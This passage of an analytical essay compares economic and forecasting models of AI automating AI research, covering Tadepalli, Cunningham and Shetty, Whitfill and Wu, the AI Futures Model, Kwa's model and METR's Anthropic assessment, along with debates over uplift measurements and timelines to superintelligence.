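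Tadepalli argues that his approach makes better use of past data, because the task structure connects the result to trends such as the time horizon. That is true, but the connection depends on the 15 long tasks. The aggregate approach needs fewer assumptions, but its result applies only to the present. Companies would have to repeat the measurements as AI improves, because the model doesn't determine how the response will change.

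Ord raised a similar objection to local measurements of r, and Cunningham and colleagues respond by putting back into their model some detail that a single number for capability can't represent. In one version, AI can improve only one of two necessary steps in training. If the two steps cost the same and AI makes one of them free, the total cost only halves, and progress stalls unless AI can also improve the other step. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. In another version, AI gets much better at optimising algorithms but not at most other work, so an explosion in algorithmic efficiency could leave the rest of the economy almost unchanged. They consider such a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one.

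### Apples within a robot's reach

Growth spurts are the main prediction of Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*. They compare possible improvements to an algorithm with apples on a tree. People can reach every apple, though slowly. AI agents pick much faster, but only up to a certain height. If q is the share of apples within the agents' reach, the share still on the tree is

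q × e^(−human picking − agent picking) + (1 − q) × e^(−human picking)

The first term counts the low apples, which both can pick, and the second counts the high ones, which only people can reach. Each kind of picking equals the money spent on it multiplied by the rate at which that money yields apples.

Suppose a company's AI agents can find 40% of the possible improvements, and find them ten times as fast per dollar as people do. The company does best to spend only on agents until they have found five sixths of the improvements they can reach, which is a third of the total. Getting that far with people alone would have cost more than twice as much. After that, people are better value, and each dollar spent on them finds the same percentage of the remaining improvements as it did before. The agents have therefore given the company a one-time jump without changing its pace afterward. A new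 generation of agents that can reach more of the improvements produces another jump.

In Tadepalli's model, research always needs the same tasks, so automating one of them helps from then on. In Cunningham and Shetty's model, each improvement can be made only once, so they need two numbers to describe the state of research, one for the easy improvements that remain and one for the hard ones. Two companies can have equally efficient software, but if agents have already worked on one company's code, new agents will find much less to improve there. An aggregate model would give the same forecast for both companies.

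A series of jumps could still become an explosion. In a second version of the model, each apple makes the next generation of agents taller. Improvement sustains itself if the apples in each newly reachable band of the tree raise the agents' reach by more than the height of the band. Like r above 1, this condition requires each gain to produce a larger one. But the outcome here depends on how many undiscovered improvements lie just beyond the agents' current reach, which nobody knows.

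The evidence for jumps comes mostly from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Between May 2024 and early 2026, contestants cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes. Muon, a training method that people developed during the competition, reduced the time by 21%. AI systems found two improvements that saved about 1% each. On a different project, the researcher Andrej Karpathy ran agents for two days, and they tried about 700 changes, kept about 20, and made training 11% faster.

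METR (2026) measured this idea with the expenditure horizon, the budget above which people become better value than agents. The Decoder reports that the best agents' horizons in the speedrun were in the low thousands of dollars, compared with about $250,000 of human effort so far. People need roughly $2,500 of labour for each further 1% improvement, so by this measure an agent stops being the better choice after an improvement of roughly 1%.

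These results fit the model well but are dated. The newest models METR tested were GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, but Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 were available by the time The Decoder wrote about the study. The speedrun is also a hard test for agents, since people had already found many of the easy improvements. Cunningham and Shetty expect overall progress to look smoother than their model suggests, because companies release new agents often and each human discovery gives the agents more to work on.

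### Can researchers replace experiments?

Neither Tadepalli's model nor the apple-picking model includes the computing power needed for experiments. In Tadepalli's data, research input has grown by 0.86 log units a year if it counts only staff, and by 1.15 if it also counts compute for experiments. Including this compute would lower efficiency returns from 1.07 to 0.80, which is too low for an explosion. That change is about as large as any that came from dividing research into tasks.

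In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure whether researchers can make up for a shortage of compute. Their aggregate model combines labour and research compute in a CES function. If the elasticity of substitution between the two is above 1, an explosion requires r to be above 1, as usual. If the elasticity is below 1, the available compute caps research effort, and an explosion would require ideas to get easier to find as technology improves. In that case, a fixed number of human researchers could also cause an explosion.

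Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded to changing prices between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, and the companies bought far more of it for each employee, as they would if computing power could replace people. The estimated elasticity from this comparison is 2.58.

Whitfill and Wu's second version counts experiments instead of raw compute. As AI models grow, a realistic test of a new idea needs a larger training run, so they divide each company's research compute by the compute it used for training. Training runs grew so fast that a near-frontier experiment became more expensive relative to wages, even though chips became cheaper. This version gives an elasticity of −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero.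 An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

The same 27 yearly observations therefore support opposite conclusions about an explosion, and the difference does not come from the number of tasks. Neither estimate is very secure. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute. This assumption makes the number of frontier experiments, one of the two inputs in the second version, constant. If companies ran more or fewer experiments over time, the result could be badly wrong. The ratio is also in doubt, since Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs.

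The higher estimate depends on how compute prices are calculated. When Whitfill and Wu use another method, it falls from 2.58 to 0.89. They describe the results of such checks as qualitatively similar, but this change takes the estimate below their threshold. Crossing the threshold might not matter much in practice. If labour and compute have equal weights in the formula and start at the same level, unlimited AI labour could raise research effort at most twofold with an elasticity of 0.5, but roughly 300-fold with an elasticity of 0.89. A 300-fold limit would rule out an infinite explosion but still allow years of very rapid progress.

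Which version is right depends on how much small experiments reveal about large models. Most past efficiency gains depended on scale, which suggests that small experiments often reveal too little. But Cunningham and colleagues suggest that the gains may have depended on scale because researchers expected to have more compute every year and so looked for improvements that work at large scale. With a fixed supply of chips, people or AI might look for different improvements and find them. AI could also learn to predict the results of large training runs from small ones more accurately than people can. Each chip would then support more useful experiments, and the ceiling would rise even if researchers could never replace experiments.

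## Does a forecast improve when the model has more parameters?

The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, and Thomas Kwa's simplified version has eight. Both describe research at a leading AI company and share most of their structure, so comparing them shows fairly directly what the other 25 parameters contribute.

### Coding first, then research taste

The larger model is AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). The same forecasting group wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during that year. The model divides a takeoff into three stages. The first ends with an automated coder, an AI that could replace a company's entire coding staff. The second ends with a superhuman AI researcher, which also matches the best human researcher in "research taste", the ability to choose research directions, select experiments and learn from the results. The third ends with superintelligence.

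The model separates the two skills because they speed up research in different ways. Faster coding gets experiments ready sooner, but the company soon runs short of computing power to run them. Better taste gets more out of each experiment, so it drives most of the later acceleration. If taste were the only thing improving after full automation, progress would accelerate when

doublings of research taste per doubling of effective compute > β

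where β again measures how fast ideas get harder to find. This is the usual condition on the returns to research, with better judgement in place of more copies. With the parameters of Eli Lifland, one of the developers, each doubling takes 20% longer than the last in the median case. In 38% of his simulations, the doublings get shorter.

The December 2025 version dated the automated coder by extrapolating METR's time horizons to the point where AI could plausibly replace all coders. The median guess for that point was a horizon of about 125 years of human work. The model then adjusted for growth in compute and staff, and for AI's help with research. Lifland's parameters gave a median date of late 2030. His own forecast was mid-2032, to allow for mistakes in the model and for shortages of training data, which the model leaves out.

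The group's earlier model, from April 2025, had put a similar milestone in 2027 or 2028. Lifland's median moved about five years later, mostly because of better modelling rather than new evidence. About two of those years came from estimating a smaller effect from early automation, partly because the old model had mistakenly left out diminishing returns to software research. Another year came from counting the compute that experiments need, and another from expecting slower growth in compute and staff. Better modelling can evidently change a forecast a lot, but none of these corrections requires 33 parameters, since Kwa's model covers all three with eight.

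### Kwa's two equations

METR published Kwa's version in February 2026. Apart from the assumed growth of staff and compute, it consists of two equations:

change in S per year = [L/(1 − f)]^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

f/(1 − f) = (C × S / E)^v

- S is the efficiency of AI software, L the number of human researchers and C the supply of computing power, so C × S is effective compute.
- E is the effective compute at which AI can do half of all research tasks.
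- α and ζ (zeta) determine how much research output rises with more labour and more compute.
- v is the speed at which better AI turns into more automation.

The first equation is the research equation with a separate term for compute. Its labour term, L/(1 − f), contains the speed-up formula from the first section, which computer engineers call Amdahl's law. The speed-up is twofold at 50% automation and 100-fold at 99%.

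That speed-up applies only to labour. Kwa's α ranges from about 0.1 to 0.35. With α at 0.2, automating 99% of the tasks raises research output only about 2.5-fold. In most of his simulations, research output grows 300- to 3,000-fold by 2035, so growing computing power must account for most of the increase.

The second equation is another way of writing the S-shaped curve that Kwa uses for automation. Each time effective compute grows by a certain factor, the ratio of automated tasks to human ones is multiplied by a fixed amount. Kwa's main assumptions are:

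- Software efficiency was growing fivefold a year in January 2026.
- AI could do between 25% and 50% of research tasks at that time.
- Going from 50% to 73% automation takes between 4.5 and 67 times as much effective compute (1/v between 1.5 and 4.2).
- β is between 0.3 and 1.
- Labour's share of α + ζ is between 12% and 35%, and the sum is between 0.8 and 1.
- Human staff doubles every year until 2029 and then grows by 10% a year.
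- Compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and more slowly afterwards.

The median date for 99% automation is in 2032 (Kwa gives the middle of the year in one place and the end of it in another). A calculation by hand gives a similar date. Multiplying fivefold by 2.6-fold gives 13-fold yearly growth in effective compute. If that continues, and f and 1/v start in the middle of their ranges, AI reaches 99% after 5.7 years, in autumn 2031. Most of the first equation describes the feedback from automation to research, but ideas getting harder to find and slower growth in compute roughly cancel it out. Setting 1/v to either end of its range moves the date to early 2029 or mid-2034, while moving today's automation share between 25% and 50% changes it by little more than a year.

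### What Kwa left out

| | AI Futures Model | Kwa's model |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of research work | Coding and research taste | One |
| Substitution between tasks | Slight (σ about 0.33) | None |
| Automation of coding | Complete at some level of capability | f approaches 100% but never reaches it |
| Substitution between labour and compute | σ about 0.87 | σ = 1 (Cobb-Douglas) |
| Measure of AI capability | Time horizon, in the first version | Effective compute |

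Most of Kwa's simplifications delay automation. The exception is the Cobb-Douglas function, which allows unlimited compute to produce unlimited progress even with a fixed staff. He argues that the ratio of labour to compute changes only 10- to 100-fold over the period he simulates, too little for the choice of function to matter much. One of the AI Futures Model's developers replied that this doesn't hold in their model, where AI can automate coding completely. The Cobb-Douglas function is therefore reasonable for forecasting progress up to full automation, but not beyond it.

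Kwa's simpler model forecasts 2032, close to Lifland's forecast for the automated coder, although the milestones differ. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Kwa took many of his values from other forecasting models and from asking people, and his compute path approximates the one in the AI Futures Model.

Kwa's smaller model does not reproduce the takeoff. Software efficiency in its simulations grows very fast but slower than exponentially, and nothing in its equations would let research accelerate once AI has better judgement than any person. With Lifland's parameters, the larger model gives a 26% chance that superintelligence arrives within a year of the automated coder, while Kwa's model gives no estimate of this.

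Cutting parameters can also make a forecast look more certain than its author is. The same developer thought Kwa's model gave an implausibly high probability that AI will have automated 99% of research before 2040. Kwa agreed that he was less certain than the forecast suggested.

### A parameter worth 21 years

Kwa objected most to the "doubling difficulty growth factor", because changing it could move the forecast date of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. This parameter measures how much harder each doubling of the time horizon is than the one before. If each doubling is a little easier than the last, the horizon grows faster than exponentially with effective compute.

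Recent data show how sensitive a forecast is to the assumed change in doubling time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons on METR's mostly software tasks double about every 3.6 months and that public models reach up to 27 hours. A horizon of 125 working years is about 13 doublings away. If every doubling takes 3.6 months, AI reaches that horizon in late 2030. If each takes 10% less time than the last, AI reaches it in early 2029, and if each takes 10% more, in mid-2034. The full model gives a wider range of dates, partly because compute and staff grow more slowly after the first few years, which makes the remaining doublings take longer.

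Nobody can determine this parameter from the curve. METR's horizons have been growing faster since 2024, as they would if each doubling were getting easier. But Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the model's developers, pointed out in December 2025 that companies had also begun spending much more on reinforcement learning, which would raise the growth rate only temporarily. He also asked whether an automated coder would need a horizon of one month or 100 years. At the latest doubling time, going from one month to 100 years would take three years.

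Kwa proposed measuring uplift instead, meaning how much faster people work with AI than without it. The developer who replied to him doubted that uplift would narrow forecasts much, because there was little evidence about its level or trend. The two agreed that uplift might become the better measure by the end of 2026.

In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that relying on time horizons had "huge weaknesses", and they gave uplift the most weight in a new version of the model. They also described a model with only three parameters, which assumes that uplift minus 1 doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's values were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. With these values, uplift minus 1 has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which puts the automated coder in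 spring 2028.

The AI Futures Project found that the full model gave similar dates with uplift as its input. The full model's estimate of the uplift needed is 32, but using that figure in the three-parameter version adds less than four months. Using uplift as the input made the forecast much less sensitive to guesses about the endpoint, while the number of parameters had little effect on that sensitivity.

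### The November surprise

The first serious test of these forecasts came in November 2026, after METR staff had spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before, measured on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

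Lifland, Halstead and colleagues concluded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that AI was progressing 1.7 times as fast as it otherwise would. Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a speed-up by November had been below 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive one.

Kwa's model would not have predicted the 1.7-fold speed-up either. With each parameter at the middle of its range, his equations give an f of about 56% in November 2026, and software improves about 1.2 times as fast as it would without AI. Even with the largest α he allows, a 1.7-fold speed-up requires an f of at least 78%.

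How badly either model missed depends on an uncertain measurement. METR's estimate has a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 and ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable choices. Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4, and AI's part of that would be about 1.3, not far above Kwa's figure. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how METR arrived at its 80%.

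The AI Futures group responded with several forecasts of when a superhuman AI researcher will arrive.

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Straight-line extrapolation of research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Trend in uplift gained per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Trend in the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI automates | late 2027 |
| Exponential growth in the uplift that staff report | mid-2028 |
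| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

All the authors now think this milestone will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development, and they give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

The full model's date is the earliest in the table and probably the least reliable. It comes from runs that had been very unlikely under the model, and if those runs match the data for the wrong reasons, their later course is weak evidence for the forecast. Requiring them also to match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026 moves the forecast later. Lifland and colleagues looked for reasons why their model had been wrong but reached no firm conclusion. Still, unlike the extrapolations, the full model estimates how further automation would change the pace afterwards.

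Tadepalli objects to the new forecasts for reasons that apply to models of any size. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026), he argues that Anthropic has probably also increased the computing power it uses for experiments, since doing so is more worthwhile when researchers become more productive. If that compute had grown at twice its usual rate, it could account for a 1.24-fold speed-up without further help from AI. He adds that METR's findings concern AI research, so they don't show how quickly a superhuman researcher would lead to AI that beats experts at everything else. In the AI Futures Model, that step is one more milestone along the same path. Forecasters who expect slower progress usually think the step needs data from outside AI research, which the model doesn't represent.

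### Why past data cannot choose

A common way to test a model is a backtest, which runs it on data from an earlier period and compares the result with what happened. Kwa wanted to do this but decided it wasn't feasible, because AI automated very little research before 2025. Suppose f was 5% in 2024. By Amdahl's law, labour would have been 5% more effective, and with α at 0.2, research output would have been about 1% higher. No record of AI progress is precise enough to reveal a difference of 1%. A model with no automation would fit the data as well as either of these two models.

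Data from 2025 onwards help more. Kwa argued that if AI could do at most 20% of research tasks at the start of 2025 and 37.5% a year later, the automation curve must be steep, which counts against dates as late as 2049. This reasoning still relies on the shape of the curve. The table compares Kwa's S-shaped curve with one of the same kind that levels off at 60%. Both fit his two figures exactly. (For simplicity, both assume steady growth in effective compute.)

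| January | f, no ceiling | f, ceiling at 60% | Labour speed-up, no ceiling | Labour speed-up, ceiling at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 20% | 20% | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 2026 | 37.5% | 37.5% | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 2027 | 59% | 51% | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| 2028 | 78% | 57% | 4.5 | 2.3 |
| 2030 | 95% | 60% | 21 | 2.5 |

A forecaster could easily mistake one curve for the other in January 2027, because measurements of f are rough. By 2030 the two curves predict very different outcomes. Adding parameters makes this problem worse, since a more flexible model can fit the same few points in more ways.

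A bad model can also produce a good forecast. The April 2025 model, which had a known mistake, forecast a superhuman coder in 2027 or 2028, and its corrected successor forecast one in 2032. If the group's latest forecasts are right, the correction made the date less accurate. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, scored the scenario and found that measurable progress was about 65% as fast as predicted, a figure they later raised to about 75%. Most other forecasters erred in the opposite direction. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters, the public and AI experts had all expected too little. A forecaster could have been right over those 18 months by assuming a faster trend, without having a better account of takeoff.

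### Measuring uplift

Measuring f and v directly would be a better test. Kwa suggests running randomised trials of how much AI speeds up work, grading transcripts of coding agents for success and difficulty, and surveying laboratory staff. Researchers could find v by repeating such studies over time or by giving older models the tasks that people now give newer ones. In July, Cunningham and colleagues asked AI companies for much the same information.

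The figures available so far are far apart. In the table, the last column shows the automation share that each implies under Amdahl's law.

| Evidence | Speed-up | Implied f |
|---|---|---|
| METR's study of developers | 1.04 to 1.2 | 4% to 17% |
| Staff that OpenAI researchers would give up to keep the newest AI | 1.7 | 40% |
| Poll of Anthropic research staff, March 2026 | 4 | 75% |
| Code merged per Anthropic engineer, compared with 2024 | 8 | 88% |
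| Informal polls at Anthropic, October 2026 | 12 | 92% |

None of these measures quite what the models need. METR thinks its result is too low, because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. The OpenAI researchers compared the newest AI with GPT-5.2 rather than with no AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives the eightfold figure for the second quarter of 2026 and says it almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since it counts lines of code regardless of their quality. In a later post about that figure, Kwa noted that others at METR disagreed with his assumptions and conclusion.

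"Four times as productive" is also ambiguous. One person who works four times as fast is probably worth more than four people, who would duplicate some of one another's work. The AI Futures Model counts such a person as worth 16 people, which raises the implied f from 75% to 94%. Tadepalli uses the same rule to show how extreme some of the reports are. Under this rule, if AI made every researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best models, and Tadepalli doubts that the researchers would agree with that.

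Research taste is harder to measure than coding speed, but some data are now available. Anthropic collected 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken an unhelpful detour. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, preferred the best model's suggestion to the person's choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Because Anthropic picked moments when people had chosen badly, the test doesn't compare people and AI fairly, but it can be used to compare models with each other.

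Kwa's model has no parameter that a test of taste would help estimate. The AI Futures Model has one for how quickly taste improves as effective compute grows, which helps determine whether progress accelerates in the third stage. After seeing early results from another test of taste, Lifland raised his estimate from 2.1 to 2.3. His AI Futures Project colleague Kokotajlo kept his at 3.
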